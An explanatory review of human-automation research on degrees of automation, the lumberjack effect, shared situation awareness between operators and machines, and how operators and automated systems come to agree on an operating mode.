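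The active version was supposed to help operators plan by highlighting periods when several drones would need attention at once, but it produced the worst scores in the busier session. Predictions for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 or 15 minutes ahead, yet operators under pressure treated them all as equally likely. They kept asking commanders to postpone targets, which added to their workload. They had more information about the future than the other groups, but they used it at the expense of their current tasks.

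This result also shows that a level number can predict little. Cummings and Mitchell cite an earlier drone study by Ruff and colleagues in which operators performed best and had the best situation awareness when the computer needed their consent to act. A follow-up study found no difference. The active version resembled this consent arrangement, but a change in shading and a set of predictions made it the worst of the four versions.

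Workload alone can also put an operator out of the loop. One overloaded participant tried to manage all four drones at once and left one circling a target for nearly five minutes before noticing. Another dealt with two drones at a time and did better. Mitchell and colleagues found that most of the drones' waiting time came from operators not realising that a drone needed attention. They expect a firm limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, because more automation would not easily remove these delays.

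### A pump that slows down

*Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) tested what happens when the automation breaks, which the drone experiment did not. At Idaho National Laboratory, an American government research centre, sixteen employees ran a simulated chemical plant, each spending about 10 hours on training and trials. They had to keep seven quantities, such as tank levels and concentrations, within set ranges.

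In manual mode the operator controlled every valve and pump. In intermediate mode the computer warned of a coming problem and proposed a solution, which it carried out if the operator agreed. In automatic mode the computer ran the plant and the operator intervened when necessary. Customers sometimes changed their orders, and sometimes the automation failed or a pump lost flow without any explicit indication. The table gives the average number of seconds that something was out of range in the minute after each event.

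| Mode | After a new order took effect | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Automatic | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Automatic mode was best for normal changes and worst for faults. Safety shutdowns after a fault were also about twice as frequent in automatic mode as in manual. A fourth mode, which let operators delegate parts of the process, fell between intermediate and automatic on both measures in the table.

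It is less clear that lost awareness caused the difference. When the researchers froze the simulation and asked what had happened in the previous three minutes, operators averaged 5.81 out of 6 in manual mode and 5.73 in automatic. Manual operators scored slightly lower when asked what was currently out of range, perhaps because more things were out of range, which made the question harder. These gaps are small compared with the nearly threefold difference in performance. Operators in automatic mode also had to take the faulty pump out of automatic control before adjusting it, and this extra step may have caused part of the delay.

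Performance also improved with practice. Across all modes, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of trials to 8.1 on the fourth, even though everyone had already passed a competence test.

### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They argue that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, partly because operators lose situation awareness. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

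"DOA" stands for degree of automation. A system has a higher degree if the machine does more within a stage of the task or helps at later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each one and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. In the simplest case, without ties, this is

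τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. If performance improves at each of three increasing degrees of automation, τ is 1. If the two highest degrees swap places, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is about 0.33. The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
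|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit of more automation in routine operation is the best-supported result. The other results are in the predicted direction overall, but individual experiments disagreed. Five of the nine experiments that measured recovery found that it worsened with more automation. Of the 11 that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found a gain.

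These figures measure how consistently performance rises or falls, not by how much. The method treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so it could miss a real effect in a small experiment. It could also give a large decline and a small one the same rank.

The losses appeared greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. This would fit the idea that people stay better informed when they have to choose the action themselves. But only two of the six measured recovery after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on little evidence. Rovira and colleagues' battlefield experiment is one of the six, so it is not separate evidence for the boundary.

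### Nuclear crews

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effects among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. The crews carried out procedures with varying amounts of computer help. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The predicted drop in workload did not occur, and crews handled failures no worse at higher degrees of automation.

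Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues objected on five grounds:

- The failure was a valve that did not close, while the computerised procedure system went on working.
- The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings were important, and an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
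- The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in handling failures.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine gains with losses after failure.

The objection about awareness is strong. In Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a presentation of their nuclear research, the rise in awareness is barely significant (p = 0.05). The statistical evidence from the ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty is stronger. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the awareness measure responded to differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment. That shows it measures something, but not that it measures whether operators know the current state of the plant.

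The objection about the valve is partly right, because a crew cannot miss a procedure system's mistakes if the system never makes any, so the experiment could not test that part of the model. But operators also have to deal with failures elsewhere while their automation behaves as designed. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) uses three aviation events to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. The Asiana crash supports this argument, because the crew needed to take over from an autothrottle that was working as designed.

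Jamieson and Skraaning also base their case on other nuclear experiments. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or handling failures. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, so the results are weak evidence about licensed crews. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers expected operators to fall out of the loop and flagged 17 probable cases, but after specialists examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

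In a 1998 experiment, specialists had sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by counting what the automatic devices and operators did, but they could justify almost any classification, depending on which activities they counted. An experimenter can set the level in advance in a laboratory task, but it may be hard to identify in a working control room, where many devices act at once. Jamieson and Skraaning have also argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one cannot safely be used to predict performance in the other.

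The evidence from the eight crews is enough to doubt that the laboratory figures apply directly to trained crews, but it does not show that trained crews are unaffected. A study of eight crews can easily miss a moderate effect, and the crews themselves reported more difficulty. It is reasonable to expect the lumberjack effect when a person must suddenly resume an automated task, but its size in professional work remains unknown.

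Recent research has not settled the matter. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) returned to computerised procedures in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, examining their effects on workload and trust. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings in the driving literature. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found workload similar to manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on.

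### Deciding to take over

Operators know more about a process when they hand it over to automation than when they take it back. An operator who has been controlling the process by hand knows its recent behaviour. An operator who has been supervising knows only what they noticed on the display, and often needs to take over because something unusual has happened. In the simulated chemical plant, a pump could slow down without triggering an alert, so the operator had to infer the fault from its effects before having any reason to change the mode.

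Choosing a mode is harder when the automation has been running smoothly, because each uneventful hour gives the operator another reason to trust the automatic mode but little information about how it will handle a rare fault. The busiest operators have the most to gain from automation and are also the most likely to spend the time it frees on other tasks.

Manual control can overload a person too, so taking over at the first sign of trouble isn't a reliable solution. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators who fired every weapon themselves also hit targets that commanders had withdrawn. But those operators had to act before a weapon fired, whereas under management by exception it fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The veto was useful only to someone who already knew that the target had been withdrawn.

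## What it means for an operator and a machine to share a picture of the situation

An operator and a machine can share a picture of the situation that is wrong. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, this happened if an operator missed a chat message withdrawing a target and the software went on to fire, because both had been treating the target as valid.

An operator and a machine therefore need a shared representation, not just a match. This representation consists of the compatible parts of their pictures of the situation, the system and each other that both need for the task. Researchers disagree about what "compatible" means and how the two pictures become compatible.

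### Overlap on what both need

Mica Endsley distinguishes team situation awareness from shared situation awareness. A team has good team situation awareness if every member has the awareness their job requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of the information that more than one of them needs.

The U.S. National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts both definitions. In one of its examples, an air operations officer needs to know how the weather will affect flights, and an army officer needs to know how it will affect troops and supply vehicles. They should have the same forecast, but neither has to keep track of the other's conclusions all the time.

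On this account, a drone's crew and its landing computer should agree on where the runway is and whether the drone has touched down, but the crew do not need the computer's running comparison of acceleration and pitch.

### Different parts that fit together

Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, start from the whole system instead of its individual members. They propose that every agent, human or not, has its own situation awareness, which may differ greatly from another agent's and still be compatible with it. Their example is a fire crew with a handheld gas analyser.

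| Agent | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas analyser | Senses the level of toxic gas | Compares it with a threshold | Indicates that long exposure could be harmful |
| Fire-fighter | Reads the meter | Concludes that the level is a personal risk | Expects to have to leave the building |
| Incident commander | Sees the fire-fighter pause in a doorway | Concludes that the crew are at risk | Switches to a defensive response |

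The commander never sees the meter and learns about the gas only from the pause. Stanton and colleagues think that giving each person everyone else's view could cause confusion. It is more useful for each agent to know who is likely to have which information.

They applied the idea at HMS Dryad, a Royal Navy training centre with simulators of a frigate's operations room. Observers recorded the crew's communications, and the researchers interviewed an expert about the decisions involved. From the interviews, they built a network of 64 "knowledge objects", such as threat, radar and intent. Twelve objects had at least five links to others. Identifying targets involved five of these twelve, and engaging targets involved ten. The network represents the knowledge a mission ideally requires, so it cannot show whether anyone in the room had that knowledge or whether their understanding was correct.

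In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley argues that displays and computers are sources of situation awareness but cannot have it themselves. This is partly a dispute about words, because Stanton and colleagues claim only that a device has awareness in the sense that it holds relevant information. Endsley's more substantial objection is that attributing awareness to the system could suggest that a fact only needs to be somewhere in the system. That was not enough in the drone example, where the chat window showed that the target had been withdrawn but the drone still destroyed it.

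*Distributed Situation Awareness* (Salmon, 2008) offers a partial answer with the idea of transactive awareness, which concerns the exchange of information between agents. The exchange between the drone's operator and the chat window was incomplete. But this still leaves the question of what each agent needed to know, which is the question Endsley started with.

### Common ground

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people in conversation come to understand each other. A speaker says something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod or a relevant reply. They continue until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. If the evidence is missing or wrong, they repair the misunderstanding.

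Gary Klein, David Woods, Paul Feltovich and Jeffrey Bradshaw extended this idea to teamwork. Following their work, the National Academies define common ground as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people need to carry out actions that depend on each other. Knowledge is mutual when each party also knows that the other has it. Suppose two pilots both know that the runway is wet, but each thinks the other has not noticed. Their awareness of the runway overlaps completely, but it is not common ground, so they may waste time on warnings or misread each other's caution.

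A cockpit callout turns what one pilot knows into knowledge the crew shares. On Asiana flight 214, nobody called out the selection of flight level change mode, so the instructor had no prompt to confirm or question it.

Klein and colleagues describe a typical breakdown in which one party assumes that the other knows something, but the other neither knows it nor realizes that anything is missing, so nobody asks. Mode changes that the pilot did not command easily cause this breakdown. Most cockpit displays complete only the first half of Clark's exchange, because they present the mode without checking that anyone has understood it. Some dialogue systems do ask for evidence of understanding.

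Common ground differs from shared situation awareness, as the wet runway example shows, although the National Academies treat the two terms as synonyms. An operator choosing a mode often needs to know what the machine has registered as well as what is true. The National Academies also note that some researchers have found common ground hard to apply and lacking in measures, and the complaint about measures is fair.

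### A common work space

The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc described cooperation as managing interference between agents whose goals and actions affect one another. To do this, the agents maintain a common frame of reference, which covers the situation, their plans and their roles. Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine and Serge Debernard gave this frame a physical form, the common work space, an interface where the person and the machine both enter their information, diagnoses, strategies and decisions. Each compares the other's entries with its own. If they differ, the two can negotiate, one can accept the other's version, or one can impose its own.

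They developed the idea for air traffic control. In trials with a simulated control position, a controller grouped aircraft that were heading for a conflict and entered a strategy, such as turning one aircraft behind another. The software calculated a trajectory that followed the strategy, and the controller could delegate the manoeuvre to it. This let the controller hand over part of the work of solving a conflict instead of all or none of it.

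The advantage over an ordinary display is that a disagreement about the problem can become visible before anyone acts on it. But the disagreement stays hidden unless the controller does the work of entering the relevant belief, and a controller is least likely to have time for that when traffic is heavy.

### Where the accounts come apart

Two parties can see the same display and read it differently, as when the nine 747 pilots saw VNAV ALT before a planned descent and did nothing. On Endsley's account, they shared the machine's information at the level of perception but not of comprehension or projection. Stanton and colleagues would call the two views incompatible because the descent depended on them, but their theory gives no general way to tell a harmful difference from a harmless one before something goes wrong. In terms of common ground, a check was missing. Asking the pilots to state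 when the aircraft would descend would have exposed the mismatch, and a common work space could have done the same.

Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, points out in the volume edited by Gilson and colleagues that altitude may mean height above the ground or above sea level. Two parties could therefore agree on 1,500 feet but mean different heights.

The operator's and the machine's pictures can also differ without harm. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill, in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation*, describe how people operate rovers on Mars. A signal takes between 4 and 22 minutes each way, and there are only a few chances a day to communicate. Drivers on Earth therefore send waypoints and a desired end state, and the rover uses stereo images to steer around obstacles. The rover has details of the terrain that the drivers lack,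 while the drivers know why scientists want to visit a particular rock.

Distributed situation awareness fits this case naturally, but Endsley's account fits too, because the drivers' and the rover's pictures need to match only on the destination and the limits of the drive. The two accounts are closer than the debate between their supporters suggests. *Is it really better to share*, by Salmon and colleagues, asks whether team members have the same picture or different but compatible ones. In most tasks, they probably share part of the picture and have different but compatible versions of the rest.

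What the operator and the machine both need to know depends on the operating mode. Once Watchkeeper's crew had selected Master Override, they could no longer rely on the computer to abort a landing, so they needed to know whether it had judged touchdown correctly. They now had to share more of the picture with the machine, but their display did not change accordingly.

In the last hard case, the operator and the machine agree on something false, such as the landing that Watchkeeper's computer wrongly reported to its crew in 2014. Endsley and Debra Jones call this inaccurate but shared awareness. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, use a stricter definition, under which awareness is truly shared only if it is also accurate. In Clark's terms, the exchange could succeed perfectly, with the crew understanding exactly what the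 computer had reported. A common work space would not have revealed a conflict, because the crew and the computer agreed.

The crew's agreement with the computer is weak evidence that their belief is true, since the belief came from the computer. Information from a separate source is more useful than further confirmation from the computer. Stanton and colleagues allow for such a source when they propose that one agent may compensate for another's loss of awareness. At West Wales, information from another source arrived only after the crash.

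### What a machine can hold of the operator's picture

A machine can share a representation with its operator, in a practical sense, without being conscious. It does so if it has a variable that stands for the same thing as the operator's belief, changes along with that belief, and affects what the machine does. Watchkeeper had such a variable for being on the ground but none for the crew's doubts about a landing.

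The National Academies list three models that a person and an AI system each need, and these broadly match Saget and colleagues' division into situation, operator and system. The model of the task must track who is doing what and which modes are in use. A machine's model of itself should let it warn that it may need help. *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, also by Endsley, divides the information to be shared into awareness of the task, of the agents and of their teamwork.

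People can adjust to a colleague who explains things badly. Caldwell and colleagues point out that when one partner is a machine, designers have to make at least one of the two present information in a form the other can use, even though researchers still understand little about how people coordinate informally.

An operator's goal is easier to enter into a machine than anything else about the operator, but the entry often omits the reason for the goal. On Asiana flight 214, the pilot intended 3,000 feet as the altitude for a missed approach, but the automation treated the same figure as the altitude to fly to at once.

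Attention is harder to estimate, because an eye tracker records where the operator looks, not how the operator interprets what is there. A system can estimate workload from events, as in Saget and colleagues' planned drone system, or from signals from the operator's body. Some researchers now hope to use these bodily signals to estimate situation awareness itself.

### Reading awareness from the body

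Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tested this with 31 people who flew a simulated aircraft for 24 minutes. They had to watch gauges, manage fuel, answer radio calls and take over steering when the autopilot failed. Sensors recorded their brain activity, blood flow in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The simulation paused twelve times, the screen went blank, and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions. These covered perception (such as whether a pump was on), comprehension (such as whether a tank was filling) and projection (such as whether the tank would fall below its limit within 30 seconds).

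The researchers then built statistical models to predict the scores from the signals. They measured success on data that the models had not used, with

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a measured score, ŷ is the predicted score and ȳ is the average score. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model did no better than guessing the average every time.

| Score predicted | One model using all six sensors | Separate model for each sensor, combined | Brain activity and eye movements only, combined |
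|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Projection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals clearly contained some information. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the trials, none of 50 sets of models did as well. But even the best model left about half of the variation in total scores unexplained, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are good enough yet to guide a machine during real work.

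The figures may also overstate how well a model would work with new operators. Every participant contributed to both the training data and the test data, so a model could learn a particular person's habits. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so test scores partly overlapped with training scores. A machine working with a new operator would have neither advantage.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes ten studies that compared eye movements with answers to questions asked during pauses, and four of them found a significant correlation. Eye movements and heart rate also change with workload, so a machine could mistake a busy operator who understands the situation for one who has lost track of it. These two operators need different help, and different modes might suit them.

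### How researchers measure sharing

The best-supported measure of one person's awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which researchers freeze the task and ask the person questions. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that Endsley found SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. But freezing the task is rarely possible in real operations, and the result depends on whether researchers choose the right questions.

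A researcher can compare an operator's answers with a machine's internal variables, which are usually available in a log. If the researcher asks "Is the drone on the ground?", the comparison shows whether the operator's picture of the situation matches the machine's, but not whether the operator knows what the machine has registered. To test the operator's picture of the machine, the researcher also has to ask "Has the computer registered a landing?"

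Turning two sets of answers into one score is surprisingly hard. Saner and colleagues tried it with 17 trainees in a military rescue exercise. They stopped each of five scenarios three times and asked seven questions, beginning with how many incidents the trainee knew about. For each question they scored every possible pair of trainees with

similarity = 1 − |(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ + p₂)|

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions that the two people got right. They averaged the results, and then reduced the average if the pair had miscounted the incidents. The average shared score was 0.60 before the correction for errors and 0.40 after it.

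Both figures are well above the trainees' individual accuracy, which averaged 0.27 before correction and 0.21 after, because the formula gives equal scores the highest value, even when both are low. Two people who each get 20 percent of a question right receive a perfect 1, even if they got different parts right. A pair who score 90 and 60 percent receive only 0.8. Saner and colleagues acknowledge that the formula cannot distinguish agreement between two people from agreement with the truth.

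Their correction has a similar weakness. It takes each person's counting error as a fraction of the true count, squares these errors, adds them and takes the square root. Squaring removes the difference between counting too many and counting too few. If there are three incidents, the combined error is about 0.47 whether both trainees report four or one reports four and the other reports two. That difference matters when choosing a mode, because two parties with opposite false beliefs may discover the problem by disagreeing.

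Reporting accuracy and agreement separately would be safer. Endsley and Jones do this by classifying pairs as both right, one right and one wrong, both wrong in the same way, or both wrong in different ways.

Questionnaires are easier to use, because people rate their own awareness after the task. But people cannot report a gap they are unaware of. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that such ratings mostly disagreed with the results of direct questions, and seemed to reflect confidence and workload instead. Two confident people with the same mistaken belief would appear to share excellent awareness. A machine can only answer such a questionnaire by reporting a confidence level, which may be just as wrong.

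In a thesis on distributed situation awareness, Sorensen found that such awareness was strongly correlated with good performance, and that more effective teams communicated a great deal and in a different pattern from less effective ones. However, the amount of communication is a poor measure of a machine's contribution, because software can send endless messages that no one reads.

### The charge of circularity

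Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism in 2004, comparing situation awareness to a folk model, an everyday idea that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it. No evidence could count against such an explanation, just as none could count against a loss of mode awareness inferred only from a crash. Using it also means judging the crew by what the investigator later learned was important.

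Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness can be measured separately from performance, by comparing what people believe with the actual state of the world. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, also insists on separating awareness from decisions and actions. The distinction is useful in cases such as West Wales, where what the crew knew about the weather and what they decided to do about it need separate explanations.

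*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. The association would be almost perfect if situation awareness were only another name for good performance. The finding therefore answers the objection that the concept is circular, at least for experiments that measure awareness independently, but it does not show that awareness caused the better performance.

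Dekker also rejects the idea that awareness mirrors an objective world, and thinks researchers should study people and their tools together. *State-of-Science*, a review of the competing models, suggests choosing a model based on whether the problem concerns an individual, a team or a whole system.

The objection about an objective world applies more to some parts of mode selection than to others. An autothrottle is either in HOLD or not, so a researcher can fairly mark a pilot wrong for misidentifying its mode. Whether a gusty approach calls for manual control is partly a judgement about risk, and two well-informed experts could disagree. Researchers can use a machine's log to establish which mode it is in, but not to settle which mode it should be in.

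## Whether a shared picture leads to agreement on the mode

An operator and a machine can disagree about which mode to use. Saget and colleagues expect such disagreements to shrink as the two pictures of the situation come together. Their argument has three premises:

1. Interaction makes the operator's and the machine's representations converge.
2. As the representations converge, so do preferences about the operating mode.
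3. As the preferences converge, selecting the mode becomes easier.

A machine's preference here means the mode its decision rule would select over another. Saget and colleagues use the argument to support building better interfaces, but they do not test it.

### What the two sides can pass on

Interaction between an operator and a system does not always make their pictures of the situation more alike. Saget and colleagues distinguish a non-understanding, in which the recipient cannot interpret a message, from a misunderstanding, in which the recipient interprets it wrongly. An interface that cannot interpret a command can ask the operator to clarify it. After a misunderstanding, neither side has a reason to ask for clarification, so their pictures can diverge.

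Saget and colleagues want the interface to adjust this effort to the operator's workload. In quiet periods the operator would clear up more of the ambiguities, which builds common ground and keeps the operator alert. In an emergency the interface would clear up more of them, relying on the common ground built earlier. This is a sensible use of the operator's attention, but that common ground is most likely to be out of date in an emergency.

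The machine also needs somewhere to store what the operator knows. In SMAART, Saget and colleagues' prototype, drones patrol an airbase by following gradients in a map of "digital pheromones". If part of the map becomes cut off from the rest, the drones never reach that part of the airbase. An operator who notices the gap can manually send drones to scan it, but the command does not convey the operator's belief that the patrol algorithm has gone wrong.

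Cummings, How and colleagues, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, describe a planner with a similar limitation. It keeps a map of the probability that each area contains an undiscovered target, and updates the map as the vehicles search. But it does not represent uncertainty about the vehicles' condition or abilities. An operator may want a different mode mainly because they suspect that a vehicle is failing, but the planner has no corresponding estimate that could come to match the operator's.

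### A threshold for taking over

The second premise is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose that a drone can land manually or automatically. Manual control has a fixed cost, which covers the operator's effort and the risk of a handling mistake. Automatic control costs nothing unless it fails. A party prefers manual control when

p × L > c

where p is that party's estimate of the probability that the automation will fail, L is the loss if it does, and c is the cost of manual control. If c is 10 and L is 100, the threshold for p is 0.1.

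An operator who has noticed standing water on the runway puts the probability at 0.3, while the machine's estimate is 0.02. The operator expects a loss of 30 under automatic control and prefers manual. The machine's estimate gives an expected loss of 2, so its rule selects automatic. If they share their evidence and both arrive at 0.2, the expected loss is 20 for both, so the operator still prefers manual and the machine's rule now selects it too.

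Now suppose the machine's designers counted the damage to the drone but not the possible harm to people on the ground, and set the loss at 30. The machine's threshold is then 10/30, or about 0.33. With the same estimate of 0.2, the operator still prefers manual control and the machine still selects automatic. More evidence about the runway will settle this disagreement only if it moves the shared estimate above 0.33 or below 0.1.

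| Case | Operator's estimate | Machine's estimate | Machine's loss | Operator prefers | Machine prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | 0.3 | 0.02 | 100 | Manual | Automatic |
| Same estimate, same loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100 | Manual | Manual |
| Almost the same estimate | 0.11 | 0.09 | 100 | Manual | Automatic |
| Same estimate, different loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30 | Manual | Automatic |
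| Agreement by accident | 0.05 | 0.2 | 30 | Automatic | Automatic |

The third case shows that converging estimates may not produce agreement, because two estimates can become almost identical and still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. However, the disagreement then matters little. The operator expects automatic control to cost 11 and manual control to cost 10, so by the operator's own estimate, giving way to the machine costs only 1. If both sides use the same L and c, the cost of giving way can never exceed L times the gap between their estimates. If their costs differ, there is no such limit. The second premise therefore holds in a revised form: between parties with the same costs, convergence reduces how much a disagreement matters, even when it doesn't end the disagreement.

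In the last case, the two sides agree at first only because the operator doesn't know that the machine has detected noise in its altimeter. The noise raises the machine's estimate to 0.2, but with a loss of only 30, its rule still selects automatic control. Once the display shows the noise and the operator accepts the estimate of 0.2, the operator prefers manual control. This disagreement is useful because it reveals that the two sides value the outcomes differently.

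Sharing information in only one direction can create disagreement even when both sides have the same costs. Suppose both sides start with a 0.05 estimate of the probability that the automation will fail, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each then receives a separate warning that is twice as likely to appear if the automation is going to fail than if it is not. Each warning doubles the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 0.095, and both sides still select automatic control. If the display also shows the operator the machine's warning, the operator's odds double again to 4 to 19, a probability of about 0.17, and the operator now prefers manual control. If the operator has no way to enter their own warning into the system, the machine's estimate stays at 0.095 and it still selects automatic control.

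If they share both warnings, both sides prefer manual control. Their original agreement on automatic therefore did not mean that they had no useful information to exchange. Exchanging only their conclusions would not have helped, because both estimates were 0.095 and the match might have been reassuring. An interface has to convey the evidence behind an estimate as well as the estimate.

If a complete shared picture includes the costs, the second premise is much easier to defend, since two parties with the same beliefs, costs and decision rule must prefer the same mode. But the first premise becomes much harder to defend, because interaction would have to align goals as well as beliefs. An operator can learn that the machine's loss is set at 30 and still consider 100 correct. Some costs also fall on only one party. A tired operator may put the cost of manual control at 25, and the machine's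 rule won't account for this unless its model of the operator includes fatigue.

The operator and the machine can also agree on the wrong mode. If the true probability of failure is 0.02 and both settle on 0.2, they choose manual control, with a loss of 10, when automatic control has an expected loss of only 2. The machine's estimate was right before they shared their evidence, and the disagreement might have led someone to check. The opposite error is worse in this example. If the true probability is 0.2 and both settle on 0.02, they choose automatic control, with an expected loss of 20 instead of 10.

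### From preferring a mode to selecting it

The third premise holds only if someone acts on the matching preferences. If the operator is waiting for the machine to hand over control, and the machine is programmed to wait until the operator takes it, the drone can stay in automatic mode even though manual is the preferred mode for both. When both have the authority to switch, they may also act at the same moment, and if the control toggles between two modes, the second switch will undo the first. Each side therefore needs information about what the other has chosen and who is going to act, which a shared picture of the runway doesn't provide.

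### Rescue robots

In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between understanding and mode changes. They asked 20 people to guide a simulated robot through a disaster site to a victim and back, five times each. In one mode, the participant steered the robot with a joypad. In the other, the participant clicked on a destination and the robot drove itself there.

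Ten participants used adaptable automation, in which only the operator changes the mode. The other ten used mixed-initiative control, in which the machine may change it too. At random times on each trip, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds, which made automatic driving worse. At another time, they gave the participant 30 seconds of puzzles about rotated objects, which made manual driving worse.

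After each trip, participants rated two statements on a five-point scale: "I accurately perceived the robot's intentions" and "The robot accurately perceived my intentions". The two ratings together formed a score for shared understanding. In the mixed-initiative group, people with higher scores tended to switch modes less often (Spearman's ρ = −0.66, where ρ measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1) and finish the task faster (ρ = −0.72). In the adaptable group, the score had no significant correlation with either.

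This pattern roughly fits the argument. Operators who share the machine's picture of the situation should have less reason to change the mode themselves, and under adaptable automation the machine makes no mode choices for them to agree with. But the evidence is too weak to establish the argument.

The operator's two ratings cannot show that the pictures matched, because they record only the operator's impression of each. The robot's picture was also very simple. Its switching software decided whether to change the mode by comparing the robot's speed with the speed that a path planner calculated as ideal for reaching the goal. A participant who strongly agreed that the robot perceived their intentions may simply have had a trip on which the robot rarely interfered.

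A count of switches doesn't measure agreement either. An operator may leave the mode alone because the software has chosen well, or because the operator trusts it too much to question a poor choice. The researchers had also tuned the software using data on how earlier operators switched modes to improve performance. In the drone example, this would mean giving the machine a threshold derived from people. Participants may have agreed with the software because their preferences were already similar to those of the earlier operators, even if their picture of the situation and the software's never converged.

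The correlations don't show what caused what. Participants gave their ratings after each trip, so a fast trip with few interventions could have made them feel that they understood the robot. Skill could also explain all three measures, since a quick learner would probably finish sooner, need fewer switches and feel more at home with the robot. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023), in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, analysed the same experiment and found that participants were still improving after five trips and about an hour and a quarter, although they had trained until they could complete an obstacle course without a collision.

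The results could also be due to chance. The researchers tested three ratings, including two about trust, against six measures of performance, behaviour and workload, which makes 18 correlations in each group. At the usual significance level of 0.05, about one of the 18 would appear significant even if nothing were related. A standard correction for 18 tests would require p to be below about 0.003, but the two results had p-values of about 0.04 and 0.02. With only ten people, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from −0.91 to −0.05, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent. Chiou and colleagues call for larger samples and caution against inferring causes from these correlations.

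### Drone operators who ignored the planner

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) describes another experiment, on the similar decision of when to look at a new plan. Operators supervised a team of simulated unmanned vehicles with the help of an automated planner. When the planner found a schedule that scored better than the current one, a button lit up and an alert sounded. The operator could then compare the schedules and accept, reject or try to modify the new one. Prompts came at intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

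Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, report that at least a third of operators ignored the planner's timing. In this study, consensus meant agreement about when to consider a new plan, whatever the operator then decided about it. Poor performance was associated with a lack of consensus. Operators who ignored the planner's prompts and imposed their own rapid replans increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

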